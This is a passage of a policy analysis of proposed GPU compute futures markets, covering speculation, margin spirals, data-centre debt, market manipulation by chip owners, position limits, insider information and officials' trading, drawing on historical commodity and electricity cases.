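Reserving computing capacity could partly replace storing it, but it is an expensive way to hoard. A trader who reserved 5,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each and left them idle for a month would spend $9.1 million and have nothing left to sell, because the hours would have expired. If the trader rented the chips out in the meantime, supply wouldn't fall. Hoarding by users seems more likely. An AI company that sees high futures prices may reserve a year's capacity before it needs it and keep what it doesn't use as insurance. The Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, observes in its *Annual Economic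 Report 2026* that firms facing shortages are trying to lock in capacity through long contracts, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

High futures prices could also encourage investment in data centres. Investors can buy chips, transformers and places in the queue for a grid connection ahead of time, so a speculative boom might first raise the prices of these inputs and make compute scarcer. When the new data centres opened a year or two later, there could be too much compute, and GPU rents would fall.

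Speculation could also mislead companies that treat futures prices as evidence of demand. Sockin and Xiong (2015), in *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets*, modelled manufacturers who cannot observe the world economy directly and use commodity futures prices to judge its strength. When speculators push the price up, the manufacturers may conclude that demand is strong and buy more of the commodity. GPU rents are hard to observe, so neoclouds and their customers may well rely on futures prices in the same way, at least until better data is available.

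### Evidence from onions, index funds and oil

The American ban on onion futures is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of futures trading. In 1955 two traders, Vincent Kosuga and Sam Siegel, gained control of nearly all the onions in Chicago, then bet on lower prices and flooded the market. The price of a 50-pound bag fell from $2.75 in August 1955 to 10 cents the following March. Farmers blamed futures trading, and Congress banned onion futures in 1958.

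Economists compared onion prices with and without the futures market. Holbrook Working, in *Price Effects of Futures Trading* (1960), found that prices swung less between harvest and spring once futures were actively traded. Roger Gray added the first seasons after the ban in *Onions Revisited* (1963) and found that the larger swings had returned. Aaron Johnson, who studied the years 1930 to 1968 for the US Department of Agriculture, found no clear change. Weather and harvests vary from year to year, so a few seasons on each side of a ban are weak evidence. David Jacks (2007) compared prices for several commodities before and after governments banned futures or exchanges launched them, and found that prices were generally less volatile with a futures market.

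These studies are reassuring about ordinary trading, but they predate the large funds that now buy commodities as an investment. Money in products tracking commodity indices grew from about $15 billion in 2003 to at least $200 billion in mid-2008. *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities* (Tang and Xiong, 2012) compared American commodities in the two main indices with those outside them. From the early 2000s, the prices of non-energy commodities increasingly moved with the price of oil, and the change was much stronger for those in the indices. Commodity prices in China showed no similar pattern, which makes it harder to attribute the whole change to world demand.

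Tang and Xiong's result concerns how commodity prices move together and doesn't show that index funds raised them. Singleton (2014) came closer to that claim in *Investor Flows and the 2008 Boom/Bust in Oil Prices*. He used weekly data from September 2006 to January 2010 and found that oil futures tended to rise after index investors had been adding to their positions for about three months. The result held after he controlled for stock returns, earlier oil returns and several other factors. But he had to estimate the funds' oil holdings from reports on their agricultural ones, and the period is short and dominated by a financial crisis. Hamilton and Wu (2015) found some support for the relationship in the early data, but it did not hold in later years.

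In *The Simple Economics of Commodity Price Speculation*, Knittel and Pindyck (2016) used the storage argument to test whether speculators drove the oil boom. The price of oil, which had never exceeded $40 a barrel before mid-2004, reached $145 in July 2008 and fell to about $30 by the end of that year. They worked out how production, consumption, stocks and the gap between spot and futures prices should have behaved if speculation had caused these swings. The data fit this pattern only if supply and demand hardly responded to price. They concluded that speculation had little effect, if any, and may have steadied prices slightly.

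If speculators struggled to move the price of oil, which people can store, they will probably find it even harder to move the rental price of chips, because computing time can't be stored. The main caveat is that the on-demand GPU market is tiny next to the oil market, so hoarding by a few AI companies could move prices there.

Tang and Xiong's finding is a bigger concern for officials who want to use the price as a forecast. If the same investors own Nvidia shares and the proposed exchange-traded funds in compute futures, a fall in technology stocks could pull down GPU futures even if chip supply and demand have not changed. Xing cites this research, and a model by Basak and Pavlova in which index investors make prices more volatile, in arguing for careful limits on positions and on who may trade.

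### Margin calls

Leverage lets a price move cost a trader far more than the original deposit. Suppose a neocloud sells 1,000 contracts on CME's terms at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The position is worth

1,000 × 730 × $2.50 = $1,825,000

and if the exchange asks for 15% margin, the neocloud deposits $273,750. Between mid-February and mid-April 2026, Ornn's index for Nvidia's Blackwell chip rose 48%, from $2.75 to $4.08, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans compute futures contracts*. A rise of that size would cost the neocloud $876,000, or 3.2 times its original deposit. To hedge a full year it would have sold 12,000 contracts, and if every month's price rose as much, it would have to find $10.5 million in about two months.

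Because the price rose, the sellers take the loss, and the natural sellers are neoclouds that hedge. A neocloud that rents by the hour will later recover the money through the higher rents it charges, but until then it needs cash or a bank that will lend against future rent. Oil and gas producers often avoid this problem by hedging privately with a bank that accepts a claim on their wells instead of daily cash payments, and a bank could accept a claim on chips in the same way.

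Forced trading can then make the price move larger, in what economists call a margin spiral. Suppose a fund has bought $10 million of GPU futures with $1.5 million of its own money, the minimum margin of 15%. Prices fall by 5%, so the position is worth $9.5 million and the fund has $1 million left. That supports a position of only $6.7 million, so the fund has to sell $2.8 million of contracts. If the exchange responds by raising the minimum margin to 25%, the fund can keep only $4 million and has to sell $5.5 million. Its sales push prices down further, and other funds receive margin calls of their own.

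In March 2022, the price of nickel spiralled upward. Tsingshan, a Chinese producer of nickel and stainless steel, had bet on lower prices with a position of more than 150,000 tonnes, partly to hedge its growing output. It held most of this position through private deals with banks, so the London Metal Exchange didn't know its full size. The price rose after Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine. Sellers faced margin calls, and some bought contracts back to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher. Nickel closed at about $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March and briefly passed $100,000 early the next Tuesday.

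The exchange halted trading and cancelled that morning's trades, worth about $12 billion. It said that letting them stand would have led to margin calls of nearly $20 billion and that several members might have defaulted. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued unsuccessfully over their lost profits. The market stayed shut for more than a week, so companies that based their metal prices on it had no current exchange price to use.

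In the nickel crisis, Tsingshan couldn't close its position by delivering metal because the exchange didn't accept the grade it made. Sellers of cash-settled GPU futures wouldn't have this problem, since they don't have to deliver anything. But a neocloud could, like Tsingshan, build up a large hedge through private swaps with several banks, and the exchange might see only part of it. The London Metal Exchange has since introduced daily price limits and required members to report private positions, and a compute exchange could adopt both measures from the start.

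Transformer also compares the risk with the British pension crisis of September 2022. Pension funds had used borrowed money and derivatives to hedge against low interest rates. When rates jumped, the funds needed cash at once to meet margin calls, so they sold government bonds, which pushed bond prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. The funds' long-term position had generally improved, because higher rates reduced the value of the pensions they owed, but they couldn't use that gain to meet the margin calls.

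For now, GPU futures are far too small to do damage on that scale. If CME's contracts opened and grew to 100,000 outstanding, they would cover $182.5 million of rent at $2.50 an hour, and a 48% price move would transfer $87.6 million between buyers and sellers. CoreWeave alone paid nearly ten times that amount in interest in the third quarter of 2026.

### How a fall in rents would reach lenders

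Rama Cont, a professor of mathematical finance at Oxford who advises central banks, thinks the real danger is the debt used to finance data centres. That borrowing is based on the assumption that current growth will continue, he told Transformer, and if the assumption is wrong, somebody will have to bear the loss. The loss would come "from the basic underlying structure of the AI economy" rather than from futures, although margin calls could spread it faster.

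CoreWeave shows how large the debt has become. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its interest costs for the quarter were $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million. It had $132.5 billion of future revenue under contract, so it wasn't short of customers, but investors had become nervous. *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that bonds issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October. According to *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (Reuters, 2026), the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. The real chance is probably lower, because that price includes a premium for taking on the risk.

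A simple loan shows how far rents would have to fall before a borrower was in trouble. Say a neocloud buys 1,000 chips, with servers and networking, for $40 million. It borrows 70% of the cost at 11% and repays in equal monthly instalments over four and a half years, which comes to $7.9 million a year. Power, space and staff cost another 60 cents per GPU-hour, or $5.3 million. If every chip is always rented, the neocloud breaks even at

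($7.9 million + $5.3 million) ÷ 8.76 million hours = $1.50 an hour

A fall in rent from $2.50 to $1.25 an hour would leave the neocloud $2.2 million short each year. If it had sold futures on half its hours at $2.50, the contracts would pay it about $5.5 million and the lender would get its money, provided the index tracked the neocloud's own rent. Hedging by borrowers would therefore protect lenders in a downturn and shift the loss to whoever had bought the futures. Frank Partnoy worries in Transformer that the buyers may be the investors who understand the risk least.

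Long customer contracts delay the problem. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. CoreWeave repays the loan over 54 months from February 2027. If it repays the principal in equal monthly instalments, about $870 million will still be outstanding after 36 months, and CoreWeave will have to pay that from whatever rents it can get in 2030 and 2031.

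When a borrower defaults, the collateral may have lost value too. The *Defaultable-Commodity Framework* includes this risk in its pricing model, in which a new chip that cuts the rent on older chips also makes their owners more likely to fail and reduces what creditors recover. More encouragingly, the paper reports that specialist neoclouds kept operating through the swings in H100 rents up to 2025, while the companies that failed were former cryptocurrency miners moving into AI.

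Nobody has much experience of selling a very large GPU cluster. McNulty (2026) reports in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that lenders behind a $5 billion debt deal for the AI company xAI have the right to take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 GPUs and rent it to others. She puts the failure rate of modern data-centre GPUs at about 9% a year, and argues that a cluster is worth much less without the engineers who know how to keep it running.

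The loans are also reaching a wider group of investors. *GPU 대출까지 묶어 판다⋯AI 투자, 금융상품으로 확대* (정, 2026) describes two American equipment lenders that have put GPU loans into asset-backed securities, bonds repaid from a pool of loans. GPU loans made up about 15% of one $869 million deal and 20% of another worth $407 million, or roughly $210 million in total. The rest of the first pool included oil equipment and business jets, so a collapse in chip rents would do limited harm to those bondholders. Much larger sums may follow. *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) notes that in August Nvidia announced agreements in principle with six financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion over time.

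In its June report, the Bank for International Settlements expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion on AI between 2025 and 2026. It warns that disappointing returns could cause a sudden loss of financing and a "protracted investment bust". Chip makers and hyperscalers take stakes in AI laboratories and neoclouds, which then commit to buying chips or computing from them, so one company's trouble can quickly reduce another's revenue. The Bank also sees a risk that borrowers have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Private lending funds have quadrupled their loans to the AI and information technology sectors in five years, and banks lend to those funds.

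Others at the Bank have sounded less alarmed. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", although they too said that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high expectations for earnings. Cont's ordering of the dangers seems right in either case, because a fall in rents would hurt lenders even if nobody traded futures, and today's futures are tiny compared with the loans.

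### Whether hedging would make building cheaper

Lenders already charge much less when they can count on the revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, collected the rates from company filings:

| Borrowing | What the lender relies on | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's March 2026 loan | Meta's contract and the equipment serving it | 7% |
| SpaceX's GPU lease, up to $51.3 billion | SpaceX's own credit | 8.28% |
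| CoreWeave's two newest guaranteed loans | CoreWeave's guarantee and the equipment | 9% and 11% |
| CoreWeave's first such loan, from July 2023 | CoreWeave's guarantee and the equipment | 15% |
| Fermi's equipment loans, for a campus with no firm tenant | Turbines and other power equipment | 12.3% to 16.9% |

Architect's Brett Harrison argues that a futures price would help lenders value future revenue, and that neoclouds without one have to act as "their own insurance company". Research on other industries supports him. *Risk Management and Firm Value* (Pérez-González and Yun, 2013) found that after weather derivatives became available in 1997, American energy utilities whose profits depended heavily on the weather increased their investment, borrowing and market value relative to other utilities. *The Real and Financial Implications of Corporate Hedging* (Campello and colleagues, 2011)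 found that companies that hedged paid less for loans and faced fewer limits on their investment.

The direct saving on compute would be small, though. In the example above, cutting the interest rate from 11% to 9% saves about $330,000 a year, or 4 cents per GPU-hour. Even a rate of 7%, as on the loan backed by Meta's contract, would save only 7 cents. If neoclouds had to sell futures 10 cents below the rent that traders expected, because there were too few buyers, the hedge would cost more than it saved in interest. A hedge also wouldn't protect a lender against machines sitting unrented, and CME's contracts would cover only the first 36 months of a four-and-a-half-year loan.

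A larger effect could come from how much lenders will advance. If the bank lent 85% of the cost instead of 70% because of a hedge, the neocloud would put up $6 million per 1,000 chips instead of $12 million, so it could build twice as much with the same money of its own. Its break-even rent would rise from $1.50 to $1.70. The utilities in Pérez-González and Yun's study also borrowed more once they could hedge, so larger debts may offset part of the safety that futures offer lenders.

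Shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment also limit building, according to the Bank for International Settlements, and Xing puts the time needed to build a data centre at 18 to 36 months. While those shortages last, cheaper loans may mostly let neoclouds bid more for the same chips. Neoclouds are also a small part of the build-out. CoreWeave expects to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, while Reuters expects American technology giants to spend more than $700 billion. If hedging let CoreWeave invest 10% more, the increase would equal about half a percent of the giants' total.

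### More chips, used chips and public budgets

Cheaper finance alone would hardly change who can afford a very large training run. Saving 4 cents per chip-hour would take $2.8 million off the $175 million cost of 10²⁶ operations on H100s. Futures could matter more by changing who rents the chips. When a neocloud builds for one laboratory on a three-year contract, officials can learn who the main user will be before the site opens. If futures let the neocloud borrow without such a customer, its users may change every month, and it will have to check each of them.

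A bust would cut costs much further. At $1.25 an hour, the same training run would cost $87.5 million, and many more developers could afford it. Creditors would also be looking for tenants or buyers, and might not vet them carefully. Export rules would be harder to enforce if a bankrupt neocloud's servers went to dozens of small dealers. Governments could prepare by requiring notice before anyone sells a large cluster. Lenders could help, because they usually have a list of the equipment securing a loan and its location, and they have reason to check that nobody has pledged the same chips twice.

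A glut could also help public research. After the telecoms crash, American universities formed National LambdaRail in 2003 and built a research network on fibre that carriers no longer needed. A government with money set aside could buy or rent cheap chips for its own researchers, although older chips would cost more to run than new ones for the same work.

Hedging could make such a programme easier to plan even without a bust. A research agency with $21.9 million can rent 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour. If rents rise 48% before it signs, the same budget pays for only 676. Futures bought in advance would cover most of the difference, but if rents fell, the agency would have to meet margin calls from a budget lawmakers had approved for computing.

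## Market power and the interests a futures market creates

A university or a small neocloud has to accept market rents for GPUs, but the largest owners of chips can change those rents by deciding how much capacity to offer. Futures would give these owners a new way to profit from that decision. Futures would also give traders, and perhaps some officials, a financial interest in how governments regulate AI.

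### Who makes and who owns the chips

Nvidia's lead in AI chips is smaller than older figures suggest. Xing, citing a 2023 report, puts Nvidia's share of the high-end market at more than 80%. By the start of 2026, Nvidia's chips supplied a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. But Nvidia is the only manufacturer that matters for CME's two contracts, because both track Nvidia chips.

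Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, followed by Microsoft with the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100 chips, Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over 1 million, according to Epoch AI figures cited in a post on longform.social.

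The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. Most hyperscalers divide their chips between cloud customers, their own AI laboratories and products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI can't say which of these uses is the largest, so an outsider would struggle to notice a company moving chips from one to another.

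### How withholding paid in California

California opened a competitive wholesale electricity market in 1998. Its big utilities had sold many of their power stations, and they bought most of their power in daily auctions, with few long-term contracts. In 2000 demand rose, hydroelectric supply fell and natural gas became expensive. The wholesale price of power rose from about $30 a megawatt-hour in 1999 to an average of more than $300 in December 2000. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated that sellers' market power accounted for 59% of the increase in spending on power between the summers of 1999 and 2000.

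When supply is tight, a company can earn more by selling less, especially if it has also bet on higher prices. According to American prosecutors, traders at Reliant Energy had bought power for later delivery and were losing money as prices fell. In June 2000 the company shut down most of its Californian plants for two days, which pushed prices up and rescued the traders' position. In 2007 Reliant agreed to pay $22.2 million to resolve the criminal case.

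Enron owned little generating capacity in California, so it relied on contracts and information. In January 2001 one of its traders asked the staff of a Las Vegas power plant to find a reason to shut down the next day. Enron was also the buyer or seller in every trade on its online platform, so it knew more about the market than any rival. In 2003 the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) concluded that Enron had manipulated thinly traded physical markets to profit from financial contracts. They estimated its speculative profits at more than $500 million over two years.

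FERC's most direct remedy, in the spring of 2001, was to limit prices and order generators to offer any power they had available. No American agency has a similar general power to make a cloud company rent out its idle chips. In 2005 Congress let FERC fine manipulators up to $1 million per violation per day. In 2008 and 2010 Congress closed the "Enron loophole", which had kept much electronic energy trading outside the CFTC's oversight. FERC later accused Barclays of deliberately losing money on physical power to gain more on swaps, and the bank settled for $105 million in 2017.

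California also shows the danger of too few forward contracts. A generator that has already sold its power at a fixed price gains nothing from a price spike. Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia compared California with New England and the PJM area, where suppliers had large fixed-price commitments to customers. They found that these commitments kept prices much lower.

### The same trade in GPU-hours

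Suppose customers can rent 200,000 H100s on demand at $2.50 an hour. One neocloud owns 20,000 of them, and saves 20 cents an hour on each chip it leaves idle. If it holds back 2,000 chips for a month, the index rises by 10 cents. Its profit from withholding is

ΔP × (R + 730 × N) − m × W

where ΔP is the rise in price, R is the number of GPU-hours it still rents out, N is the number of contracts it has bought (negative if it has sold them), m is the $2.30 it gives up on each idle hour, and W is the number of idle hours.

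| Futures position | Change in rental profit | Change on futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.04 million | $0 | −$2.04 million |
| 20,000 contracts sold, as a hedge | −$2.04 million | −$1.46 million | −$3.50 million |
| 50,000 contracts bought | −$2.04 million | +$3.65 million | +$1.61 million |

The neocloud breaks even when it buys 28,000 contracts. An exchange should therefore worry most about chip owners who buy futures. Hyperscalers are a difficult case because a company such as Microsoft could reasonably buy futures to hedge the chips it rents from neoclouds, while also controlling millions of its own.

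A hyperscaler can withhold chips from the rental market by assigning them to its own researchers, without having to give a reason as a power station must when it shuts down. Kutler reports that Don Wilson of DRW defends Silicon Data's indices partly on the ground that they don't depend on a few hyperscalers' prices. That protects the indices against false quotes from hyperscalers but not against a real shortage, because customers whom a hyperscaler turns away will bid up rents at the neoclouds.

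### Deliverable supply and position limits

A squeeze is a different scheme, and in its classic form it needs physical settlement. Suppose traders have sold 6,000 contracts, each requiring delivery of one H100 in March, when only 5,000 chips are free. Another trader has bought all 6,000 contracts and quietly reserved 3,000 of the chips. The sellers can find only 2,000, so they have to buy back the other 4,000 contracts at whatever price the trader asks. With cash settlement, sellers don't have to find chips, but a trader could still raise the index by reserving scarce ones.

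Position limits restrict both schemes. The CFTC sets federal limits for contracts on 25 physical commodities, none of which is compute, so the exchange would have to set its own. The usual limit for the final month before a contract expires is a quarter of deliverable supply. CME's contract covers one chip for about a month, so 200,000 available H100s would give a limit of 50,000 contracts, and 20,000 would give a limit of 5,000. In the example above, withholding would be profitable under the higher limit but not the lower one.

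It is hard to say which estimate of supply is right. Epoch AI's data cover the chips that companies own, but don't show how many they would rent to a newcomer next month. A reserved chip may return to the market if its tenant sublets it. New production won't add many H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the B300 brought in most of it. An exchange would need to revise its estimate often.

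Exchanges can set limits for something that can't be stored, as they do for electricity. In *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Certification*, Bowen (2014) notified the regulator that NYMEX was raising the limits on 177 electricity contracts. But grid operators publish how much power their areas can generate and use.

A position limit can also take effect too late. In CME Group's (2025) example of gasoline futures, a limit of 2,000 contracts takes effect three business days before the last trading day. If a GPU contract settled on the index's average over the month, a limit that began so late would miss most of the days that determine the price. Exchanges have more freedom in setting limits before the final month. According to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile, one accepted method starts from the average size of speculators' past positions, which a new contract does not have.

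An exchange's limit also applies only to trading on that exchange, so a firm could hold the maximum at both CME and ICE.

### What Nvidia and the laboratories know first

Xing compares Nvidia's influence on GPU prices to OPEC's influence on oil prices. Nvidia decides when to release each chip and which customers get it first. If it privately learns that the next chip will be six months late, it can expect rents for its B200 chips to stay high for longer than traders expect.

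A large laboratory knows how much computing power it will order next. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so its orders can be large compared with the capacity neoclouds have available. A laboratory could buy futures before reserving 30,000 chips, then profit when its own order raised the price.

In the stock market, an Nvidia executive who bought the company's shares before an unannounced launch could go to prison. Commodity law is more permissive, because hedgers always know things about their own business that others don't. A grain merchant, for example, may buy futures before announcing a large export sale. The CFTC's main rule on the subject, from 2011, forbids trading on information obtained by fraud or used in breach of a duty. It would apply to an Nvidia engineer who secretly traded on a launch date, but probably not to a laboratory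 that hedged before placing its own order.

Other traders would pay for this. Suppose one trade in ten comes from an insider who knows that the price is about to move by 30 cents. A market maker who can't tell which trade it is must charge everyone about 3 cents to break even:

0.9 × $0.03 = 0.1 × ($0.30 − $0.03)

A neocloud selling 12,000 contracts to hedge a year's rent would lose about $263,000 this way.

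The European Union addresses the same problem in energy with a 2011 regulation that requires companies to publish information such as power-plant outages and bars them from trading on it first. Xing recommends fair-disclosure rules for AI tokens too. If regulators applied such rules to chip deliveries and data-centre delays, officials would learn about changes in capacity at the same time as traders. This information could help compute governance more than the futures price would.

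### Investors in the index companies

Silicon Data's ties to the market go beyond DRW. CME's venture-capital arm and Jump, another large trading firm, also joined its funding round in August 2026, according to Kutler. 金融界 reports that Jump has formed a team to trade compute with its own money and plans to make markets in the CME contracts, and that DRW intends to use three trading teams. CME and two of the firms likely to trade its contracts therefore have stakes in the company that calculates the settlement price. Andreessen Horowitz, which urged the CFTC to allow an American market, led a $33 million investment in Ornn.

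These ties are public. CME Group (2026) described Silicon Data as "backed by global trading firm DRW" when it announced their partnership. Exchanges have also owned parts of index companies before. CME holds about 27% of the company behind the S&P 500 and lists futures on that index. But nobody outside Silicon Data can recalculate its GPU rental prices the way anyone can recalculate the S&P 500 from public share prices.

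An investor could profit by seeing the day's prices early, or by pressing for a change in how the index is calculated that favored its position. There is no evidence that any investor has done either. Ornn faces another temptation, as does Silicon Data through its sister company, Compute Exchange. Both can influence which deals take place on their marketplaces and then count those deals in the index.

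Writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, Slocum argued in *Comments to CFTC On Affiliation* that exchanges can't adequately manage conflicts of interest involving affiliated trading firms, and that the CFTC should ban such affiliations. A minority investment gives much less control than an affiliation, so banning it would be a severe remedy. The CFTC could instead require an independent firm to calculate the index, keep investors away from the data until publication, and make the company release its raw prices after a delay.

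### Small buyers and neoclouds

Futures could also weaken the largest companies by making prices easier to see. Today the seller usually knows far more than the buyer, but a startup that knows what others pay for an H100 can refuse a bad quote.

The bond market offers good evidence that public prices help customers. In 2002 American regulators began publishing the prices of corporate bond trades, which dealers had kept to themselves. Hendrik Bessembinder, William Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman found that trading costs for the affected bonds fell by about half. But that improvement came from a reporting rule, and a government could require the same for chip rentals without a futures market.

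In a concentrated industry, public prices can also help sellers. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority started publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete companies actually charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists who studied the episode thought the companies had used the figures to avoid undercutting one another. The danger is smaller for compute because a GPU index wouldn't identify individual firms, as the Danish figures did.

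A futures market might also let neoclouds borrow without a hyperscaler's support. In 2025 Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of lease payments by the neocloud Fluidstack to the data-centre company TeraWulf, and received rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. A neocloud that could show a lender three years of rental income hedged with futures might not need such a guarantee, or have to give a hyperscaler influence over its suppliers.

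In the 2010s, many wind farm developers in Texas similarly borrowed on the strength of price hedges with banks rather than long contracts with utilities. Some of those hedges obliged them to supply a fixed amount of power. When turbines froze during the winter storm of February 2021, several owners had to buy the missing power at up to $9,000 a megawatt-hour. Hedges can therefore replace a large customer, but a neocloud whose cluster failed during a shortage would owe money on its futures and have no rental income to pay it.

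There is no evidence yet that hedging in compute has helped small buyers or reduced the hyperscalers' share. According to 金融界, Carmen Li of Silicon Data says that futures can't fix weak demand or badly allocated capital.

### A financial stake in the rules

A pause on training would probably lower the rental price of compute, and a moratorium on data centres would raise it. Holders of futures would therefore gain or lose money from such rules, and would have a reason to lobby, testify or spread rumours about them.

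Traders have lobbied for policies that would make their shareholdings or bets against shares more profitable. In 2010 Steve Eisman, a fund manager who had bet against for-profit colleges, urged a Senate committee to regulate the colleges more tightly. His criticisms may have been right, but he stood to gain if the senators agreed. Even small holdings can change political behaviour. Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis stocks to trade before the 2015 election, and found that this made them more likely to vote for parties that favoured a peace settlement.

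The money at stake in futures would still be small compared with what chip owners already have at stake. If traders held 100,000 CME contracts and a pause cut rents by 50 cents an hour, buyers would lose $36.5 million to sellers. The owners of a million H100s would lose $4.4 billion in a year from the same fall. Chip owners and technology investors already have strong reasons to fight limits on training. A futures market would also create a new group who profit from restrictions, because every contract has a seller as well as a buyer.

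### Trading by officials

The officials who draft a rule would know about it before any trader. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs to trade futures or swaps, or passing it on to help someone else trade. The STOCK Act of 2012 extended the ban to members of Congress and judicial staff. Lawmakers and senior officials must also disclose trades above $1,000, including those in commodity futures, within 45 days.

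These laws have several gaps:

- The STOCK Act doesn't stop a lawmaker from holding GPU futures and voting on a bill that would move their price. The criminal law that makes executive officials step aside from such decisions doesn't cover Congress or the president.
- The Constitution limits prosecutors' use of legislative acts as evidence against members of Congress. In the STOCK Act's first ten years, they charged no member under it.
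- The ban on tips requires an official to intend to help somebody trade. A leak meant to win support for a rule might fall outside it. In 2022 a federal appeals court also threw out fraud convictions over leaked Medicare payment plans, because the government's confidential regulatory plans weren't its property.
- The Eddie Murphy rule covers only federal officials. A legislative aide in California, which has its own training threshold, would face only the CFTC's general fraud rule, and the agency would have to prove a breach of duty.

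Enforcement also depends on identifying the trader. In January 2026 an anonymous account on Polymarket made about $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president shortly before American forces seized him. Someone with advance knowledge of a new chip rule could use an offshore perpetual in the same way.

### Whether hedged firms would resist less

Futures might instead make AI rules easier to pass. In *Trading and Voting* (2003), David Musto and Bilge Yilmaz modelled an election in which people can insure themselves against the result. Once insured, they stop voting for their financial interest and choose the policy they prefer on other grounds.

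A neocloud with 1,000 chips could be in a similar position. If a pause on training cut its rent by 50 cents an hour, it would lose $4.4 million in a year. If it had sold 12,000 contracts beforehand and the index fell by the same amount, it would gain $4.4 million on its futures and have less reason to fight the pause. The buyers of the contracts would bear the loss instead, and they might be funds with little experience of AI policy and few contacts in Washington.

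The neocloud would have to hedge before the rule looked likely, because the futures price would fall once it did. It would also need to keep its chips rented, which might be difficult during a pause.

Large laboratories and hyperscalers could hardly use futures this way. Hedging a million chips for a year would take 12 million contracts, far more than a young market could absorb. GPU futures also wouldn't insure a laboratory's main loss from a pause, which would be the income from models it couldn't build. If futures weakened resistance to a pause, they would therefore do so mostly among neoclouds and their lenders. The companies that train the largest models would have as much reason to oppose a pause as before.
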